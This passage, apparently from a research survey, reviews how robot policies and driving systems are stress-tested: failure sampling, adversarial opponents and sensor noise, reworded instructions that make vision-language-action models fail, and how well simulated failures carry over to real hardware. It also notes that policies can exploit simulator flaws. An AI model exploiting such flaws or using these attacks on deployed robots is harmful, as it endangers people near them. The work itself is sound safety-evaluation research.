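AST converges on one path, so it has the mode collapse problem described earlier. An alternative is to sample failures in proportion to how likely they are. If 70% of a robot's failures come from drifting left and 30% from drifting right, the samples should show the same split.

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiFS, a method that trains a diffusion model to turn random noise into a sequence of disturbances. The model also receives a target robustness score, which sets how close to failure the rollout should come. It first trains on ordinary disturbances. Then, in each round, it generates new sequences, the simulator scores them, and the model trains on those scoring at or below a threshold. The threshold drops from round to round until it reaches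 failure.

To check the results, Delecki and colleagues used brute force to find out what the real failures looked like. For a simulated lunar lander, this took two billion rollouts and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. They then measured coverage, the share of those real failures that had a generated failure close by.

| Method | Lander: samples that fail | Lander: coverage | F-16 autopilot: samples that fail | F-16 autopilot: coverage |
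|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |
| DiFS | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |

The comparison is a little unfair to AST, which searches for only one failure. The F-16 failures also seem to form a single group, so AST's low coverage there means it found similar failures repeatedly, not that it missed a whole type. The lander failures formed two groups, and a developer who saw only AST's failures could easily have missed one. DiFS used up to 100,000 rollouts per problem, which would take 69 days on one simulator if each rollout with a VLA took a minute.

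A set of typical failures doesn't show how often the robot fails. To estimate the failure rate, a tester can use importance sampling, which makes dangerous disturbances more common and then weights the results to correct for this. If a sequence of disturbances is made 1,000 times as common as it should be, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) applies this method step by step, choosing each disturbance according to the current state. Training penalises the sampler heavily for giving a low probability to failures that do occur, which pushes it to cover several types of failure.

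### When the likelihoods are guesses

All of these methods depend on p(x_t | s_t), and its quality varies. The aircraft model came from a large body of radar data, but Lee and colleagues judged some of the failures they found to be rarer than the model implied, because real pilots receive an early warning of nearby traffic that the simulator left out. The pedestrian model was a guess. The researchers assumed that people hold their course on average, whatever the car does, and set the spread by hand.

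The assumption that disturbances are independent from one step to the next can matter even more. In the bowl example, five gentle pushes to the left had a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. But if a snagged cable is pulling on the arm, one push to the left is almost certain to be followed by another. The probability of all five is then close to 0.2, about 600 times higher. On a real robot, a lasting cause such as a snagged cable or a badly mounted camera is probably more common than a new random push every fraction of a second.

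The ranking is therefore only as good as the model's guessed likelihoods, but a tester can check how much it depends on them. The disturbances in each failure are recorded, so the tester can recalculate their likelihoods under a second model, without new rollouts, and see whether the order changes. This can't recover failures that the search missed because their disturbances were unlikely under the first model.

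Some disturbances have no obvious probability. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) attacked a highway controller by giving each of the eight nearest cars one of five commands, such as braking or changing lane. That makes 390,625 combinations per step, and because drivers react to one another, multiplying the cars' separate probabilities wouldn't give the probability of a combination. They replaced likelihood with a score from a network trained on situations that people had labelled dangerous, so the search favours dangerous driving, which isn't necessarily common. In one set-up, the median share of unsafe moments in the failures rose from 21% to 32%.

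It is even harder to estimate the probability of an instruction. A language model can assign a probability to "deposit the vessel upon the plate", but this is the probability of the words appearing in text, not of someone saying them to a robot in a kitchen. It also falls with every added word, so a short, strange command can score higher than a long, natural one. Estimating the right probability would need a large record of what people ask robots to do in particular scenes. Without one, attacks that change the wording use substitutes such as limits on edits and similarity scores, which don't measure how often a failure would occur in use.

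### Opponents that win by lying down

An attacker without a likelihood model can still obey physical limits. In *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), the attacker controls the body of another robot. In one task, a simulated humanoid has to run past another to reach a finish line. The researchers froze the runner's policy and used reinforcement learning to train a blocker against it, rewarding the blocker only for winning. Training the blocker took less than 3% of the time steps used to train the runner.

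The blocker trained as an attacker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, yet it won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker's position from the runner to find out why. The runner then won 99% of its games against the attacker, though it did worse than before against a normal blocker. This showed that seeing the attacker had disrupted the runner's play, and that the attack could be defeated.

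Strange behavior alone wasn't enough to win this game. Limp or randomly moving opponents won less than 1% of the time, but they won 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shootout. The attacker did much worse when the robots had four-legged bodies with fewer joints. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a robot is easier to confuse when it observes more of its opponent's joints, but *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the weakness persists with few observations.

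Sensor noise can also steer a robot towards a chosen mistake, as the redirection attacks described earlier do with wording. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that collects coins. An attacker that only lowers the robot's score will lead it away from the coins, while a more dangerous one would lead it into a bomb. In the paper's method, people compare pairs of short recordings, and a second policy learns the behaviour they prefer. The attacker adds small errors to the robot's observations to make the robot behave like that policy.

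### Toppling a four-legged robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues attacked walking controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and tested one attack on the real machine. Their main target was a controller from the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest. The attacker could change the speed and turning commands, add up to 3° of error to the robot's estimate of its tilt, and apply up to 15 newtons to its feet. It could change each of these by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds.

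The attacker loses a point for every time step the robot stays up, and gets small bonuses for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its motors. With a simpler controller, removing the motor bonus tripled the training time. An attacker trained on the negative of the robot's own training reward never made the robot fall. The robot loses points for walking badly, but a fall ends the rollout and stops those losses, so the attacker scored higher by keeping it upright and walking badly.

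The attacker also tends to jump between extreme values, which real sensor errors rarely do. Shi and colleagues discourage this by penalising large weights in the attacker's network, so that similar situations lead to similar disturbances. Within the limits, no single kind of disturbance toppled the main controller, but any two kinds combined did.

Random testing would have missed these failures. Four standard push tests, with forces of up to 100 newtons, never toppled the simpler controller in 1,000 trials, while the trained attacker toppled it every time. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, three made it fall. Each volunteer had only five minutes, so this result is better evidence of how hard the failures are to find by hand than of people's skill.

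For the hardware test, Shi and colleagues used false commands and tilt errors but left out pushes because they couldn't reproduce them accurately. With tilt errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in reality, though an emergency stop activated before the real robot hit the ground. With errors of up to 2°, it stayed up in both. The simulation therefore correctly predicted this weakness and roughly how large an error was needed to expose it.

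Errors of this size do occur. Motion-capture cameras showed that the robot's own tilt estimate was off by almost 3° at times as it walked on a flat indoor floor, so the 3° failure is physically possible. But the attack used a carefully timed sequence of errors together with hostile commands, and the limits are no measure of how likely that combination is in ordinary use.

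## Whether simulated failures happen on real robots

Researchers repeated the ANYmal attack on the real robot, but most attacks in this literature exist only in simulation. Some failures found in simulation may be false failures, which would not occur on the real robot, and a robot that passes in simulation may still fail in the real world. Both problems come from the simulation gap, the differences between simulator and reality that change how a robot behaves.

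### What simulators get wrong

Each kind of error can work in both directions:

| What differs | How it can cause a false failure | How it can hide a real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | The simulated rim is too slippery, so the bowl slides out of the fingers | The simulated fingers hold a greasy bowl as firmly as a clean one |
| Soft objects | A cloth modelled as a stiff sheet won't fold into the basket | A real cloth snags on the gripper, but a stiff sheet never does |
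| Motor control | The simulated arm lags behind its commands and closes beside the rim | The simulated arm goes exactly where it should, but the real one sags |
| Camera images | The rendered arm has colours that confuse the model | The renderer leaves out the glare that hides the rim |
| Delays | The simulator adds a delay that the real controller doesn't have | The simulator waits while the model computes, but a real rolling bowl doesn't |

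*EAST* (2026), which injects faults into simulated robot arms, gives a similar list and adds that the consequences of a failure can also differ. For example, a simulated glass usually survives a fall. The paper leaves hardware tests to future work.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, measured several of these errors while building SimplerEnv. The simulated arm did not follow commands accurately when they gave it the real controller's stiffness and damping settings. When they replayed the movements from a real attempt that had picked up a Coke can, the simulated gripper missed the can. They fixed this by searching for settings that made the simulated arm follow recorded real movements.

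Appearance mattered even more for some robots. Octo-Base, an early general-purpose robot policy, never succeeded with the simulator's original arm colours but succeeded 29.3% of the time with colours tuned to match videos of the real arm. On drawer tasks, the simulator ranked robots less accurately when the background and drawer were matched to reality but the arm was not than when nothing was matched. Li and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between parts of the picture caused this.

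Friction and mass had less effect, and changing them within plausible limits moved success rates by at most 15%. But these were ordinary tasks with rigid objects, and SimplerEnv largely avoids soft objects because they are harder to simulate. An attacker can look for an unusual grasp in which a small error in friction determines whether the bowl slips.

### Why an attacker finds the simulator's errors

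For an input x, the failure rate in the simulator is

F_sim(x) = F_real(x) + e(x),

where F_real(x) is the failure rate on the real robot and e(x) is the simulator's error. A tester who picks scenes at random meets each error as often as it occurs, and positive and negative errors partly cancel in the average. An attacker looks for the highest F_sim, which favours inputs with a large positive error. It also moves away from inputs with a negative error, which is where the simulator hides real failures.

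Suppose a robot fails at least some of the time in 40 out of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 20 of these, it has a real weakness and fails half the time, both in the simulator and in reality. The other 20 are false failures, because the simulator models contact with a bowl's rim incorrectly. In those scenes, the robot fails every time in the simulator but never in reality.

The attacker runs each scene four times, and the tester tries the 20 highest-scoring scenes on a real robot. All the false failures score 100%, but only about one of the 20 real weaknesses does, because each fails in half its runs and 20 × 0.5⁴ = 1.25. About 19 of the 20 scenes tested will therefore be false failures. If the tester had picked 20 of the 40 failing scenes at random, about ten would have been real weaknesses.

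Retesting in the simulator removes lucky scores, but it makes this problem worse. After thirty more rollouts, the false failures still score 100% and the real weaknesses score about 50%, so the real ones drop off the top of the list. An attacker that makes altered copies of its best scenes will use more and more of its rollouts on the faulty rim.

The scoring rules that give no reward for inputs that always fail would remove all 20 false failures here, but they would not help much if the faulty rim made the robot fail 70% of the time.

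Li and colleagues cite robot navigation research which noted that policies trained in a simulator may exploit its imperfections. An attacker trained in a simulator could do the same. The two-simulator method of Koren and colleagues can filter out some false failures, but it can't expose errors that both simulators share.

### What a hardware test can establish

A tester can check whether the same input makes the real robot fail, whether it fails about as often, and whether it fails for the same reason. The answers can differ. Octo-Base's 0% success rate in simulation came from arm colours that the real arm didn't have, so that failure didn't apply to the real robot. But Octo-Base was also sensitive to the real arm's appearance. When Li and colleagues wrapped a real arm in gift paper, the change affected Octo-Base more than another policy, RT-1-X, which matched the simulation results.

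Failure rates can also match when the causes differ. A robot might drop a bowl half the time in the simulator because the rim is too slippery, and half the time in reality because glare hides the rim. Training the robot to grip harder would not prevent the real drops. Someone deciding whether to sell the robot mainly needs the failure rate, but repairing it requires knowing the cause.

Hardware tests also need runs without an attack, because moving a policy from simulation to hardware can itself cause failures. In real trials by Zhao and colleagues, policies trained in simulation tended to finish with the gripper in a few clusters of positions, which the paper attributes to overfitting to spatial patterns in the training data. Such a policy may miss its target even without an attack.

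### Found instructions on a real arm

Srikanth and colleagues provide the most direct test of failures caused by wording. They built a simulated copy of a real table and arm, ran three rounds of Q-DIG in it, and tried some of the instructions Q-DIG found on a real JACO arm. OpenVLA-OFT, which they trained on 50 real demonstrations, controlled the arm. The table shows the results for pushing a Coke can, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

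| Instruction | Simulated successes | Interval | Real successes | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10/10 | 69–100% | 9/10 | 55–100% |
| Found prompt 1 | 4/10 | 12–74% | 0/10 | 0–31% |
| Found prompt 2 | 7/10 | 35–93% | 8/10 | 44–97% |
| Found prompt 3 | 4/10 | 12–74% | 5/10 | 19–81% |
| Found prompt 4 | 10/10 | 69–100% | 10/10 | 69–100% |

Prompt 1 clearly causes failures on the real arm. The robot never succeeded with it but succeeded nine times with the original wording, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. The evidence for prompt 3 is weaker. The robot succeeded five times with it, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Prompts 2 and 4 caused little or no trouble.

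Ten trials give little evidence about whether the failure rates match. Even the gap on prompt 1, between four successes and none, would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the true rates were equal. The similar counts on prompt 3 are no more informative, because they are also compatible with true success rates of 20% in simulation and 75% in reality.

The average success rates hide larger differences between simulation and reality on individual prompts. Across the four prompts found, the robot succeeded 62.5% of the time in simulation and 57.5% in reality, but the two rates differed by 40 points on prompt 1.

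Both of the prompts that caused most failures in simulation also caused failures on the real robot. This is encouraging, but two prompts for one task can't show how often failures happen only in simulation. The simulated and real arms may also have used different model weights, because Srikanth and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on simulated demonstrations for their other SimplerEnv tests and may have done the same here. If so, the agreement is more impressive, but any disagreement would be harder to explain.

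### Hazards and misshapen objects

Zhang and colleagues tested RedVLA's kind of attack on real Franka arms controlled by π0 and π0.5. The robot had to put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl, which it did more than 90% of the time in normal conditions. The researchers then laid a knife on the target object or placed cups as obstacles along the arm's path. The robot picked up the knife in the cup and pear tasks, and knocked over the obstacles in the carrot and pear tasks. The researchers ran ten trials per task and report unsafe behaviour in more than 80% of them.

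If that figure holds for each task separately, the robot behaved unsafely in at least nine out of ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 55%. The paper gives no simulated rates for the same scenes, so the trials don't show whether the simulator predicts how often the danger occurs. They do show that real robots make the same kind of mistake, probably because they too repeat their usual movement despite the hazard. Predicting this mistake requires an accurate path for the arm but hardly any knowledge of friction.

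Goel and colleagues ran a harder test, on failures that depend on contact. They 3D-printed two of the deformed plugs their search had found and ran 40 real insertion trials with each. They also printed a deformed mustard bottle and a deformed screwdriver for 20 grasping trials each.

| Object | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Original plug | 96% | 90% |
| Deformed plug 1 | 25% | 22.5% |
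| Deformed plug 2 | 45% | 55% |
| Mustard bottle, original and deformed | – | 80% and 30% |
| Screwdriver, original and deformed | – | 90% and 35% |

With 40 trials, the confidence interval is roughly 15 points either way, so the match on the plugs is much better evidence than Srikanth and colleagues' counts. Goel and colleagues also describe contact failures on the real robot. The deformed plug rotated in the gripper when it touched the socket, and the deformed bottle slipped.

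The conditions favoured transfer, though. The plug controller works from measured positions instead of camera images, so rendering errors couldn't affect it. Its developers had also trained it with a method designed to carry assembly skills from simulation to reality. Goel and colleagues caution that their simulator only approximates contact and friction, and that other tasks and objects may transfer less well.

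### Simulated driving failures on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, also ran real-world versions of tests that the simulator predicted would be safe. They tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, an open-source driving system, as it turned right at a junction where a pedestrian hesitated in the road. The search varied when the pedestrian started walking, how far they walked before stopping and how long they waited. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, a little more than the distance from the car's centre to its front bumper.

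Fremont and colleagues found that about 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. They chose seven to repeat on a real track with a pedestrian dummy. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but were similar to failing tests, and two had passed and were similar only to other passing tests.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
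| Safe, but similar to failing tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe tests around it | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs predicted to be unsafe were unsafe, and 93% of the runs predicted to be safe were safe. Both tests that failed in simulation also failed on the track, one in two of four runs and the other in three of four. The number of tests matters more than the number of runs here, because repeated runs of one test share any simulator error that affects it.

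Repeats of the same test varied a lot. In one failing test, the closest distance was 2.06 metres on one run and 6.19 metres on another. Some of this variation came from the equipment rather than the simulator, since someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To separate the two, Fremont and colleagues simulated several of the runs five times each, using the actual timings from the track. The simulated paths still differed more from the real path than from one another. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator didn't properly model the slight uphill slope.

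The causes also varied between runs of the same test. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another unsafe run of that test, it detected the pedestrian but kept switching between giving way and going ahead. This switching probably caused four of the six unsafe runs. In the remaining unsafe run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Fremont and colleagues diagnosed only the track runs, so nobody knows whether the simulated failures had the same causes.

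### How well simulated success predicts real success

Researchers have run larger comparisons of a different kind on robot arms, testing whether the policies that do well in a simulator also do well in reality. Li and colleagues tested this for SimplerEnv with six policies on tasks for a Google robot. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success averaged 0.924 over three groups of tasks, where 1 means that real success rises in a straight line with simulated success and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

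They also measured how badly the simulator misranks policies. For each policy, they found the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it. The average of these differences was 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points, so the simulator mostly misranked policies that were about equally good.

The six policies included three versions of one model, saved at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. A simulator doesn't need to be very accurate to distinguish an untrained policy from a trained one, and a wide spread of ability tends to raise the correlation.

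*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) repeated the comparison with five newer VLAs: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7. It covered nine tasks, with 11,800 simulated rollouts and 1,115 real ones. The table shows the correlation between simulated and real success for different kinds of change.

| Simulated benchmark | Appearance | Layout | Wording | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
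|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.09 | – | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| REALM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

SimplerEnv's average correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.40. The drop doesn't prove the first result wrong, because the robot, tasks and models had all changed. Five policies are also very few for estimating a correlation. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.72 from five points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.98. Still, the drop is a reason not to assume that SimplerEnv's original figure applies to current robots.

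A simulator's accuracy can also depend on the robot. *AutoEval* (2025), which describes a system for testing real robots with little human help, found that SimplerEnv sometimes matched reality well, such as when robots had to open a drawer. But a policy called Open-π0 did very badly at putting an eggplant in a sink in simulation, although it often succeeded in the real world. An attacker searching for Open-π0's failures on the simulated task would therefore have found many that would not happen on the real robot.

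### Why matching averages aren't enough

A simulator can predict a robot's average performance perfectly and still be poor at finding its real failures. In the earlier example, the robot failed in 40 of 1,000 simulated scenes, and half of those failures were false. Suppose there are also 40 scenes in which the real robot fails half the time but the simulated one never does. The simulated robot fails in 3% of all rollouts, because it fails half the time in 20 scenes and every time in another 20. The real robot also fails in 3%, because it fails half the time in 60 scenes.

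The averages are identical, and the correlation would also be perfect if the numbers of such scenes rose and fell together from one robot to the next. Yet half of the failures in the simulator don't happen on the real robot, and the simulator misses two thirds of the real failures.

Correlation studies also use ordinary scenes or changes chosen in advance. Li and colleagues, for example, changed the table's surface. New solid colours reduced success by 4% in reality and 2% in simulation, while patterned surfaces reduced it by 25% and 24%. This is good evidence that the simulator captures the average effect of a patterned table, but weaker evidence that a real robot would fail on the one pattern, out of thousands, that an attacker picks because the simulated robot fails on it.

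A fairer test would run two sets of failing scenes on the real robot, one from the top of the attacker's list and one drawn at random from all the scenes that failed in simulation. If many more of the attacker's scenes failed only in simulation, the search would be exploiting the simulator's errors.

### Wording and contact

Failures caused by wording will probably carry over to real robots better than failures caused by contact, because a sentence is the same in the simulator and in reality, while a simulated bowl only resembles a real one. Changing the wording also leaves the scene alone. If the simulated rim is too slippery, the robot will probably drop the bowl with the original instruction too, so the problem will appear in the clean run. But an attacker that moves the bowl or bends its rim can create a contact error that wasn't in the clean run.

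The advantage is only partial, because the robot combines the words with what it sees. An unusual instruction might be just clear enough with a real photograph but not with a rendered image. The instruction might also make the robot grasp the bowl at an odd angle, so that the result depends on friction.

The evidence so far is mixed. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports that VLA-Arena's correlation with reality was highest for changes in wording, while SimplerEnv's was lowest for them. The paper also scores each kind of change by how much it hurts a robot, from 0 for the least harmful kind to 1 for the most harmful. Wording scored 0.24 on real robots, 0.03 in VLA-Arena and 0.47 in REALM. Relative to other changes, VLA-Arena therefore made robots look less sensitive to wording than they are, and REALM made them look more sensitive. The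 closest match between simulated and real failure rates for any discovered attack comes from Goel and colleagues' deformed plugs, which fail through contact.

### Failures that the simulator missed

Nearly all hardware tests start with a failure found in simulation and check whether it also happens on the real robot. This can expose false failures, but it can't find real failures that the simulator missed. To find those, someone has to take tests that the robot passed in simulation and run them on hardware, which is slow and labor-intensive. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up the track, and another half day for around 25 runs.

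One failure occurred on the track but not in simulation. The car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation, the second-largest distance among the seven tests. On the track, it came within 1.94 metres in one of three runs, a very near miss.

Missed failures could easily outnumber the ones a search finds, because a good robot passes most simulated tests. Here, about 98% of the tests were safe in simulation. If one in fifteen of those were unsafe in reality, as on the track, missed failures would make up 6.5% of all tests. Correctly predicted failures would make up only about 1.3%, or 62.5% of the 2% that failed in simulation. This probably overstates the problem, because Fremont and colleagues deliberately chose some of the safe tests for the track because they were similar to failing ones. The other safe tests had no failures in five runs, but the true failure rate could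 still be as high as 45%.

Ruling out failures that simulation misses would take far more runs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the tests passed in simulation fail in reality, a tester would need about 300 hardware runs on randomly drawn tests, all without a failure. Measuring how close each run came to failing would give earlier warning. In one test that Fremont and colleagues had classed as clearly safe, the car stayed 5.45 metres from the pedestrian in simulation, but one run on the track passed with 29 centimetres to spare.

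## Replacing or correcting the simulator

Few testers can run every policy hundreds of times on hardware, so they need a failure signal they can trust before they test on the real robot. Some researchers have replaced the physics simulator with edited photographs or generated video. Others keep it and try to remove or correct its errors.

### Predicting failure from edited photographs

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, do without physics. Their program, RoboART, never runs a rollout in the changed conditions. It works as follows:

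1. The tester picks a change, such as blue lighting or a different table height.
2. An image editor applies the change to real camera images from the start of ordinary episodes. It makes four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects all four.
3. The robot's own network turns each edited image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the network has extracted from the image. The program measures how far this is from the embeddings of the most similar ordinary images.
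4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the program flags the image as an anomaly.
5. The predicted success rate is the share of images that it didn't flag.

The program sets its threshold so that the share of ordinary images it flags matches the robot's normal failure rate. The two policies tested succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions, so the program flags about 35% of ordinary images. If it then flags 80% of the images with blue lighting, it predicts 20% success under that lighting. Setting the threshold this way guarantees roughly the right average for ordinary conditions, but it doesn't show that the robot fails on the particular images the program flags.

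The hardware tests covered two grasping policies, both smaller and simpler than VLAs, under twelve changes: three colours of light, three colours of table, four distracting objects, a person standing close by and a different table height. Each policy made at least 20 real attempts under each change, for more than 500 in total. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Majumdar and colleagues describe these errors as roughly what noise would produce with 20 trials. Noise could explain the 10-point error, since even a perfect method would show an average error of up to about 10 points with 20 real trials and 100 edited images per change, but the 19-point error is nearly twice that.

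RoboART ranked the changes well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 between predicted and real success. It correctly predicted that changing the table height would do far more harm than having a person stand nearby. RoboART also ran its anomaly detector on real photographs of the changed conditions, with errors of 20 and 21 points. These figures are noisy because there were only about 20 photographs per change, but they suggest that the main problem is probably the assumption that an unfamiliar image means a failed attempt, rather than unrealistic editing.

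RoboART can't detect a change that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier bowl. It uses only the first moment of an episode, and it edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so a new object may have a different shape in each. It also needs access to the robot's neural network. An attacker rewarded for anomalies would look for the strangest picture, which the robot might handle well. RoboART makes more sense as a low-effort way to decide which conditions to try on hardware than as a reward.

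### Running the policy inside a video model

A video model trained on robot recordings can predict what the cameras will see after each movement. Majumdar also worked on *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), in which Google DeepMind uses its video generator Veo 2 this way. The policy receives an instruction and images from four cameras and chooses its next movements. Veo generates the images that should follow, the policy responds to those, and the loop continues for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

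Nobody has to specify the bowl's shape, mass or friction. The tester describes a change to the scene in words, an image editor alters the overhead picture, and another version of Veo generates the other three views.

The team compared Veo's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot, using eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks. In 80 ordinary combinations of scene and instruction, Veo ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. The team also edited scenes to add a coloured cloth, small or large soft toys, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and rebuilt these scenes on a real table. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that the toys would lower the success rate least and the unfamiliar object would lower it most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but this estimate is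 imprecise because the team tested so few kinds of change.

All eight versions belong to one family of policies. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits an error in the model.

Veo also let the team look for dangers that would be reckless to stage. The team generated pairs of scenes and requests, and a language model kept those with a hazard that was clear only from the picture and the request together. In the generated videos, the robot touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!" and shut a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside when told to close it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

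This is good evidence that the method can find real dangers. But the paper gives only examples and doesn't report what share of the predicted dangers recurred on the real robot, so the rate of false failures is unknown. The language model also filtered the scenes before the robot ran, and nothing rewarded the scene generator for causing failures. An attacker that learned from each failure would be much more likely to exploit Veo's weak points.

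### What an attacker could exploit in a video model

A physics simulator may get the friction of a bowl's rim wrong, but it keeps the bowl in the scene after the gripper touches it, which a video model doesn't guarantee. In one of the Veo videos, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that objects in its generated videos sometimes disintegrate or change shape after contact.

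Suppose the simulator merges a shiny spoon with the bowl beside it when the gripper arrives. The robot fails in the video, and the attacker starts adding spoons to every scene, just as it would exploit the faulty rim described earlier. Such errors are probably most common in unusual scenes, where an attacker also tends to search. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) points out that a learned simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial step that an adversary learns to revisit. A survey, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), recommends testing learned simulators against policies that actively exploit their errors.

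*RoboWorld* gives broken videos their own score, so a tester can discard them instead of counting them as robot failures. This filters out a video of a bowl melting, but not one of a bowl slipping believably when a real bowl would have stayed put.

Video models can also make failures look like successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes models that show a completed task after a failed grasp. Its training method cut the average error in predicted success from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than real robots. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both video models tested made tasks easier than in reality, the opposite of Veo's error, so a tester can't assume that all video models err in the same direction.

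A learned simulator can miss failures partly because its training data contained none. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) covers simulators rebuilt from 10,000 rows of walking data that included no falls. Policies trained in the single-network versions fell in at most 0.2% of episodes there, but in all 80 episodes with conventional physics. An attacker looking for falls in such a simulator would find almost none and might conclude that the robot was safe.

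High correlations don't rule out these problems. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success for six policies. But its model receives the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, so the policy never reacts to a generated image. If those actions come from a real run, the tester has already tested the policy on hardware.

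Red-teamers need a simulator to be accurate near the boundary between a policy's success and failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video models on 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate in a physics simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points. Running the policies in the best video model for each kind of change identified the harder scene in 69% of pairs that differed in an object's position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size. Repeating the runs in the physics simulator identified it at least 95% of the time.

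In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut success from 100% to 0%. Four video models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Across all pairs and models, 95% of the predicted changes were too small. That figure partly reflects the choice of pairs, since almost any wrong prediction will be too small when the actual change is very large. Still, these models would give an attacker little help in finding the bottle angle that causes failure.

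The video models were even worse at showing where a task goes wrong. The model that best predicted differences in success between policies did so with a correlation of 0.60, but its correlation for the stage at which policies failed was only 0.05. A developer might therefore work on how the robot places objects when the real problem is its grasp.

### Varying the physics

A tester who keeps the physics simulator can draw new values for friction, mass, motor delay and camera position from plausible ranges before every rollout, instead of relying on one guess for each. Roboticists call this domain randomisation and often use it in training.

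Suppose the friction coefficient between the fingers and the bowl is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the bowl slips below 0.45. A simulator that always uses 0.42 will report failure every time. If the program draws values evenly from the whole range, the failure rate falls to 12.5%, and an attacker looking for high failure rates will try other scenarios. The program has to draw the values at random, because an attacker that could choose them would pick the lowest friction.

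Randomising the friction removes false failures that depend on one unlucky setting, and it needs no extra rollouts. But if the failure occurs at a coefficient of 0.42 and that is the real value, the failure is real and randomisation mostly hides it. Measuring the friction would be better in that case. Randomisation also can't correct anything outside the chosen ranges. A cloth modelled as a stiff sheet stays stiff at every friction value, and a faulty success predicate still scores the rollout wrongly.

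### Requiring two simulators to agree

Another test is to repeat the failure in a simulator built with different software. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tests a driving system in two simulators and reports a failure only if both agree. Together, the simulators predicted failures in a digital twin (a detailed simulation of a small physical car) better than either did alone. This result doesn't show how well they would predict failures of the car itself.

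The benefit depends on how many errors the simulators share. Suppose a real robot fails in 50 of 1,000 scenes. Each simulator reproduces 80% of those failures and produces false failures in 5% of the other 950. For simplicity, assume that the simulators reproduce the real failures independently.

| Test | Real failures found | False failures | Share of findings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 40 | 48 | 46% |
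| Both, with independent errors | 32 | 2 | 93% |
| Both, with half of each one's false failures shared | 32 | 24 | 57% |

Requiring the simulators to agree discards eight real failures in either case. It removes nearly all the false ones if the errors are independent, but only half if the simulators share many errors. Two simulators that use the same 3D model of a bowl, the same success predicate and the same rigid cloth could easily produce the result in the last row. A physics simulator and a video model would probably share fewer errors, but the video model is inaccurate near the boundary, so requiring its agreement would also discard more real failures.

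*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents MultiSim, which runs tests in several simulators while it searches for failures. Nearly 100% of the failures it found were "valid", which here means that they didn't depend on the simulator, not that a real car failed. MultiSim can also use machine learning to predict when simulators will disagree, which makes the search more efficient.

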